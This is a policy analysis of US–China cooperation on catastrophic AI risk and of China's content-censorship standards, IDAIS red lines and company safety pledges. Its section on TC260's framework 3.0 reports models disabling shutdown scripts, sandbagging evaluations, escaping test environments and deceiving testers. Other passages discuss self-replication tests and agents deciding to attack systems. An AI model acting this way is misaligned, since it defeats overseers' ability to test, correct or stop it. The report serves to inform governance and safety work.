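# Western AI safety engagement with China: catastrophic-risk cooperation and the censorship objection

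## What "AI safety" means in China, and who in the West is engaging

Since 2023, some Western scientists, policy researchers and AI company staff have worked with Chinese counterparts on catastrophic risks from AI. These are risks of mass casualties or irreversible large-scale harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control (people being unable to correct or shut down an AI system). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a voluntary AI safety pledge that Western researchers have interpreted as a promise to guard against such risks. Chinese rules also require these companies' models to comply with political censorship. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, reports that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standard on what generative AI may not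 produce. Critics conclude that "safety" in a Chinese pledge largely means political control, and that Westerners who take the pledge at face value are naive. Supporters of engagement reply that an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control would hurt everyone, even if Chinese chatbots censor topics such as Taiwan.

### One word for safety and security

Part of the disagreement arises from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including the political security of the state. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, so a translator from Chinese has to pick one, sometimes almost arbitrarily. China's main standard for generative AI has "security requirements" in its own English title, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "safety" instead,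 because the text deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

So readers can learn little from the phrase "AI safety" in a Chinese document without checking what it covers there. The standard just mentioned, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives it at least three meanings. The first is child protection, and providers of services suitable for minors must let guardians limit how long a child uses them. The second is data security, and developers need a person's consent before training on their personal information, with separate consent if the information is sensitive. The third is political control, and the list of safety risks at the back opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. For loss of control, readers have to turn to a different document,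 TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes the principle that AI must always remain under human control. TC260, the national committee that writes many of China's technical rules on cybersecurity and AI, also administers the standard.

### How the censorship of a model works

The legal basis is a set of interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Chinese state's official political values. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that providers must also file services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities" with the authorities, through their local cyberspace office. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI rules by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, shows that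 regulators already used this test in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to decide which recommendation algorithms needed filing.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and AI services, is at the top of the system. A company that wants to offer its own model to the public must complete a filing with the CAC before launch. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only needs a simpler registration with the local office. In both cases, the product must show which filed model it uses and the filing number.

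The standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what a company must do before filing, starting with its training data. Developers must sample each source before collecting from it, and they may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". They must then filter all the remaining data with keyword lists, classifier models and human spot checks.

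The standard's appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, has eight. They include subversion, "harming the national image" and undermining national unity and social stability, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine risks concern discrimination, for example by gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Most of the list would be familiar to a compliance lawyer in Brussels, except for the items at the top. It has no entry for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

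To check a model against the list, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

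There are two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model must refuse, and the other contains questions it must *not* refuse, which have to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore cannot pass by having the model refuse every question about China. After launch, the provider employs staff to monitor output and suspends users who keep entering forbidden material.

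The standard is somewhat less binding than a quick reading suggests. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended national standard, and the figures for the question bank are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text mentions a question bank only as an example of a measure that developers may adopt. The 90 percent pass rate, however, is an unqualified requirement, and the introduction ties the whole standard to the filing process, so a company that wants its service on the market has good reason to follow the appendix too. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) doubts that Chinese companies always will, given how fast they rush out new models.

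The filing system is in use. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps and functions as of 31 October 2026 in its 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That was up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC also pursues products already on the market. In July 2026 it reported that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, as the law firm Merits & Tree records in its AI monthly, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Political speech is only one part of what counts as "illegal information".

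None of this regulation is aimed at catastrophic risk, and people who favour cooperation agree. When the final standards came out, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and reports on it in English, noted that they dealt with current harms and did not address emerging frontier risks (its *AI Safety in China #21* covers the release).

### Catastrophic risk in official documents

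TC260 deals with the frontier risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. The framework is not binding, but researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, value it as a sign of how China's AI policy community thinks about risk and as a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

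The three versions cover the same topics in increasing detail. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its application, and those that affect society indirectly. It also briefly covered catastrophic risks. According to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, Version 1.0 mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and that in an extreme case it might develop self-awareness and escape human control.

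Version 2.0, released in September 2025, kept both dangers and added measures to address them. Geopolitechs lists kill switches and mechanisms for rolling a model back to an earlier version among the new technical measures. TC260 also introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

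In version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, TC260 uses the term "catastrophic risks" and calls for work on shared international norms for dealing with them. The preface raises the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. The risk list describes models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A text box gives cases reported in the industry: models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that underperformed on purpose once they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Western safety researchers worry about the same behaviours.

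Version 3.0 also has a subsection on cyberattacks, in which TC260 warns that an attacker can now launch a complex attack by giving orders in plain language. It adds that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system, in the worst case causing a large incident without warning.

Biology has had less consistent attention. The worry about weapons knowledge goes back to version 1.0, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks where AI meets biology, together with loss of control. But an earlier issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #24*, describes an official white paper on arms control that warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals without mentioning biological, nuclear or cyber misuse. The same issue covers a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank accepted that advanced AI might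 escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The detail in version 3.0 suggests that opinion may have shifted since then, but a passage in a non-binding document is weak evidence. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC data centre, also acknowledged in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster on the framework, that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

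The framework also covers more than catastrophic risk. Its list includes deceptive models, "illegal information" in a model's output, and "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, which is plainly a complaint about the United States. TC260 considers all of these *anquan* risks.

### Who is engaging

The Western side is a loose collection of people and small organisations. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, helped organise the early meetings. The best-known scientists involved are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

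Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer study Chinese AI policy at Carnegie. Sheehan argues that official uses of *anquan* have begun to include international concerns about existential risk, and Singer sees the December 2024 pledge as a sign of consensus between developers in the two countries. Some laboratory staff agree, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

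Their Chinese counterparts mostly hold senior posts in universities and institutes close to the state. Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the IDAIS series with Bengio and Russell, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, have spoken alongside Bengio at a forum that Concordia AI runs.

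The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, is the central body on the industry side. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also secretary-general of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which the 17 companies made their pledge. Wang (2025) writes in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, a news report on a follow-up to that pledge, that Yu was at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai with Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that works on AI safety at home and abroad, hosted the meeting.

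It would be hard to find partners in China with no connection to the content rules. The standard lists Tsinghua, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company among its drafting organisations. Yao, Zhang, Zhou and Xue are not among the individual drafters, but Colville found that two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the standard.

Members of the Western AI safety community disagree about all of this, sometimes within a single company. Clark stresses shared concerns, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian states, in an essay discussed in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). China's foreign ministry rebuked Amodei on 14 September 2026, the same day that TC260 published version 3.0, which calls for norms on catastrophic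 risks. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering".

Sceptics in Washington go further than Amodei. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports their view that Beijing has a long record of deception in arms control and will use AI talks as cover for its objections to export controls. Colville criticises the pledge but thinks scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. He wants them to be clearer about what their Chinese partners mean by "safety".

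## The case for cooperating on catastrophic risk despite censorship

The case for engagement rests on treating cooperation on catastrophic risk and criticism of Chinese censorship as separate questions. A person can find China's content rules indefensible and still want Chinese and American scientists to exchange information about engineered pathogens. The argument has four premises, some much better supported than others.

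### The argument for separation

Catastrophic harms cross borders. An epidemic that a terrorist started with help from a Chinese chatbot would reach Europe just as surely as one started with help from an American chatbot. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, because anyone can download such a model and its developer can never recall it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that China is pushing open-weight models, while the larger American firms mostly keep theirs closed. Western governments therefore have a direct interest in how carefully Chinese companies test their models, even if those models are censored.

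The argument also assumes that a government can censor its citizens and still want to keep control of its AI. These aims are compatible, and a party that polices chatbots for political slips has, if anything, an extra reason to dislike a system that nobody can switch off. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, includes a call for mankind to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026.

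It is less clear what Xi meant. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford roundtable on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that China's leaders share the worry of Western safety researchers. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to mean preserving human judgment and power. Someone could have that concern without having considered that a model might hide its abilities from testers.

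The historical premise is that rivals without shared values can cooperate on a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union censored its press and jailed dissidents, and American officials worked with it anyway. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several examples. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped advance arms control agreements. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly unarmed observation planes over each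 other's territory, using sensors with a pre-agreed resolution.

The analogy is weak in places, because governments owned the warheads and could count them, whereas companies build AI models and anyone with the files can copy them. This kind of cooperation also doesn't always last, as when the United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. But the precedents do show that it is possible to work usefully on safety with a censoring state. Presidents Biden and Xi cooperated in a small way in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

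### What rivals could share without giving much away

The remaining premise is that cooperation can stay in areas where neither side reveals much. Bucknall and colleagues examined this directly. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and Bengio is a co-author, so one would expect them to be sympathetic. They nevertheless take the security worry seriously. For each kind of joint research they ask whether it would advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening to do damage. These are their ratings:

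| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (shared standards and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (checking claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
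| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to declare every training run above a certain size and wanted to check the declarations. Engineers from both countries would develop a method for confirming how much computing a data centre had used. Each side would learn whether the other's figure was true without needing to learn how the model worked.

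An inspector inside a data centre might still see which chips it contains, where they are vulnerable and what security systems protect them. A dishonest partner could also plant a backdoor in the verification method and use it later to fake compliance. Some proposed devices work independently of the chip's design, so the two sides would have to show each other less. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing the method in the open and paying people who find flaws, to make a backdoor harder to hide.

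Jointly testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge of such weapons to write the questions, and some of that knowledge would pass to the other side. The testers also need good techniques for drawing out everything the model can do, and the same techniques can make a model better. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and developers have since put it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Verification carries less risk because it mostly confirms a claim that one side has already made, whereas an evaluation uncovers something new.

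The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Methods for verifying computing use are also at an early stage. There is some interest on the Chinese side, though. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong wants scientists in both countries to develop independent checks that would not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong concedes that some decisions, such as where to place red lines, would remain political.

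Protocols get the best ratings, but they could become political too. One proposal is for countries to adopt a common definition of an "AI incident" so that they can compare their records. China's standard for generative AI counts an answer that harms the national image as a safety failure, and Western negotiators would have to keep such answers out of the definition.

### Three claims that need different evidence

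Supporters of engagement often make three claims without distinguishing them. The most modest is that talks are worthwhile even without trust in China's promises. To support this claim, they need only show that talks yield useful information or a channel for emergencies, with tolerable downsides. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments have also explored a system for notifying each other of AI incidents.

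It is a bigger step to infer Chinese intentions from Chinese commitments. Statements alone cannot establish intentions, because a government may have several reasons for making them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment think the Chinese state backs CnAISDA, the network of AI safety institutions, mainly to take part in global discussions. Chatham House discusses Xi's call for human control alongside his plans for WAICO, a new international AI organisation through which China hopes to counterbalance American influence over AI norms. Better evidence would be behaviour that involves a sacrifice, such as a company delaying a launch after a bad test result. The value of the December 2024 AI Safety Commitments as evidence of intentions therefore depends on what the 17 companies did afterwards.

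The most ambitious claim is that China worries about the same risks as the West. Its best-known version is the headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us", which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used in the 28 July 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 422* (Clark, 2025). The text under the headline covers only one paper, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities. The leading models beat human experts at finding errors in biological lab protocols, but none of the models could carry out a complete cyberattack at the time. The laboratory also tested whether AI agents would copy themselves onto other machines without supervision, and found the greatest risk in Alibaba's Qwen models.

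Clark saw "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks in this paper and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on when they release a model. From this he concluded that Chinese and Western researchers agree to some extent on what to study. He also noted that the Shanghai researchers had left out what he called the "don't say tiananmen eval", a test many Chinese companies use to check whether their models follow party doctrine.

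So Clark's evidence supports a claim about scientists at one state-backed laboratory, but not the headline's broader claim about China. It is fairly good evidence about those scientists, because a laboratory writing for show would be unlikely to identify a Chinese company's models as the most likely to copy themselves. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the laboratory's work a significant step, though "far more nascent" than comparable work in the United States and Britain.

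A month before the newsletter, Clark had told a congressional committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and must also get safety right (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025), so he was not arguing for an end to competition either. Two days after the newsletter, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cited him as an example of a growing Western belief that Chinese views on safety are converging with Western ones, and disputed that belief.

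### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS is the best-known attempt to put separation into practice. It first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The joint statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories warned that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, and they asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted every copy of a system shut down immediately if it crossed a red line, but they left defining the red lines for later.

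They supplied them in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories describe as a list to build on:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
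- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
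- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Words like "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation. But three of the lines are strict, because they prohibit an ability as well as an act. A model that could launch a ruinous cyberattack by itself would cross the line even if it never launched one.

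To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to demonstrate through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross the lines. Under the toughest proposal, a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI regulations met global standards.

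Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, counted 24 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the four founders of IDAIS. Two came from major Chinese developers: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The newsletter also mentions UK government officials, but the organisers' list has none.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is an organiser's account of a private meeting, and the officials could express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

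The Venice meeting, on 5–8 September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) begins with emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on minimum measures, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" that signal danger.

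The Safety Assurance Framework is aimed at developers. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

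Verification would let governments check whether developers, and perhaps one day other states, are telling the truth. The signatories mention independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, and want international funds to pay for the research. They also want governments to "carve out" AI safety as a field in which academics and engineers cooperate, apart from the contest over AI capabilities. The censorship debate is about separating safety from human rights rather than from rivalry, but the reasoning is much the same.

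The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 dealt mainly with deception by AI systems. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the signatories warned that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could help verify, and systems that are safe by design. They again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Two staff members of CAICT, the state-affiliated think tank behind the AI Safety Commitments, signed the statement. Yao praised Shanghai's potential as a world hub for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

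The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. In the statement published by Tsinghua AIR, the signatories predict that attackers with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They write that frontier systems can already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, which is close to the ability they had ruled out in Beijing two years earlier.

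This time the IDAIS signatories wanted more than voluntary pledges. They called for a legal compact under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and a delayed release, which they considered particularly important for open-weight models. They also asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of open-weight models' training data, and governments to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. The demands on open-weight models would fall heavily on Chinese companies, so the Chinese signatures are more significant here than on a general warning. Tsinghua University publicised the signatures in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from a Chinese arms control association and an American nonprofit, is similarly narrow, focusing on keeping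 modern biology away from non-state attackers.

### What the statements leave out

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention censorship or state surveillance of citizens, and neither does the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement. This omission makes it much easier for people like Fu Ying and the CAICT staff to sign. It does not necessarily mean the Western side is indifferent to these issues, since Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice statement.

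Several of the proposed safeguards would also be useful to a censor. In London, the signatories asked developers to verify users' identities, monitor for misuse and coordinate with law enforcement. Chinese providers must already suspend users who keep entering forbidden material, and a system that can identify someone planning a poisoning can also identify a dissident. The signatories limit their biological monitoring to high-consequence misuse, and they ask for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy" in the cyber measures without saying what those safeguards are.

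The Oxford statement has a smaller ambiguity. In the English version, advanced AI must align with its designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values", where the Chinese version has "social norms and values" (社会规范与价值观). Core socialist values would fit either wording.

IDAIS signatories sign as individuals. Zhang Peng's signature does not bind Zhipu AI, the signature of an Anthropic researcher in Venice does not bind Anthropic, and no government is obliged to act. The documented influence on policy consists mostly of people promoting the ideas elsewhere. Two months after the Beijing meeting, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, urged governments and companies at the Seoul summit to seek consensus on red lines, according to AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, includes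 similar calls by Tse and Zhang Ya-Qin.

The closest link between IDAIS and Chinese rule-making is TC260's AI safety standards group. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, who took part in the Shanghai dialogue, chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement, is a vice-chair. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The appointments give people who know IDAIS's arguments a say in writing the next standards, though they do not prove that IDAIS has changed any Chinese standard.

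## What Chinese firms promised and what they have done

The AI Safety Commitments are easier to test than a statement signed by scientists, because the companies that signed them train and release the models. CAICT's industry alliance, the AIIA, launched the commitments on 24 December 2024. Most of the best-known Chinese AI companies signed: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek, and ByteDance through its cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the signatories.

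### The six clauses

The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), sets out what each company promises to do:

1. **Safety teams:** name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a team to assess risks, and define "realistic safety risk baselines". Companies that open-source a model also promise "appropriate" safety measures.
2. **Testing:** have experts red-team each model, meaning attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses, before every release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
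3. **Data:** watch for data poisoning (someone planting bad examples in the training data), encrypt operational data, and stop models from leaking private information or business secrets.
4. **Infrastructure:** monitor hardware and software, run regular simulated break-ins, and prepare an emergency response.
5. **Transparency:** disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
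6. **Research:** study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

A company could keep all six promises without ever asking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. The testing clause lists fields where Chinese companies hope to sell AI rather than those where AI might kill people. The closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", and there the companies promise only research. The promises don't mention core socialist values either, although the word for "safety" in the Chinese title, *anquan*, can include them.

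### What the Seoul text has that the Chinese one lacks

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at an international summit in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how they would keep risks below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

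The Chinese text has no equivalent. Its "realistic safety risk baseline" is a little like a threshold, but each company defines its own and doesn't commit to any action if a model exceeds it. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) suggests an economic reason: Beijing wants AI to drive growth, and red lines might have looked too restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies.

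Singer nonetheless stresses that the two texts are similar. Both include red-teaming, transparency and basic research, some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He overstates the similarity by describing both as promises to look for severe threats, since the Chinese testing clause doesn't mention any. But the Chinese companies did promise more on data and infrastructure security, and they included a specific line on open-source models.

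Singer also gives a good reason to take a voluntary Chinese pledge seriously. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The current pledge could also become regulation, though it would still lack thresholds unless they were added.

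Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). All three also signed the Chinese pledge. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Safety frameworks were becoming common by then, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide that had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early Western frameworks, in which developers set conditions for halting development if their safeguards proved insufficient.

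Chinese companies have a domestic example to copy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with early-warning indicators and red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and several other dangers. Under it, developers must not further develop or deploy a model that crosses a red line. But the framework is a guideline, and the 17 companies have not signed it.

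### The July 2025 disclosures and the disputed second text

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. It gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. In July, CAICT and the AIIA launched a website with short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that month's World AI Conference describes the summaries as fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. An outsider could not use them to check whether, for example, DeepSeek had red-teamed a particular model before releasing it.

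American companies have an uneven record on voluntary promises too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was just over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. Generic summaries like the Chinese ones would probably not score well on such a test, but the American average is not high either.

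At the same conference, on 26 July, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui led the release of a longer text with seven clauses. Observers disagree about what it was. An AI Frontiers article that Singer co-wrote treated it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". A reader replied below the article that this was "highly misleading", because the new text was a plan for future work and so had no signatories yet, and because DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first pledge. Xue Lan calls it an updated version that companies signed.

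The text of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) best fits the description "updated version". Its first five clauses are nearly the same as those of the December 2024 pledge, and they read as promises rather than tasks. CAICT's announcement presents the framework as an extension of that pledge and mentions working with "signing companies" (签署企业) to implement it.

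It is harder to establish whether companies signed this version. The announcement lists no signatories, and according to its opening paragraph, the members of CnAISDA launched it. CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, not companies. The new website showed the original 17 companies plus five more, which Concordia AI counts as new signatories, so DeepSeek's supposed absence is poor evidence that it had backed out. The five newcomers add little because none is a leading developer of frontier models. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity.

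The changes to the wording have received less attention than who signed. In the revised sixth clause, companies promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". This is a step towards addressing catastrophic risk. At the same event, Yu warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology, but the clause does not mention such weapons. It also drops the references to agents and robots and the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The newer text is therefore somewhat stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. A new seventh clause commits companies to take part in international dialogues and share their experience of managing risks.

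### What companies did in 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, came closer to making a sacrifice out of caution. It announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares its abilities with those of American models. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. It also invited maintainers of open-source software to have a GLM model scan their code for bugs.

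A delay like this gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the weights. It is also what one would hope for from a company whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the IDAIS red line on cyberattacks. Still, a delay costs a company much less than a cancellation, because it can sell access to the model while it holds back the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

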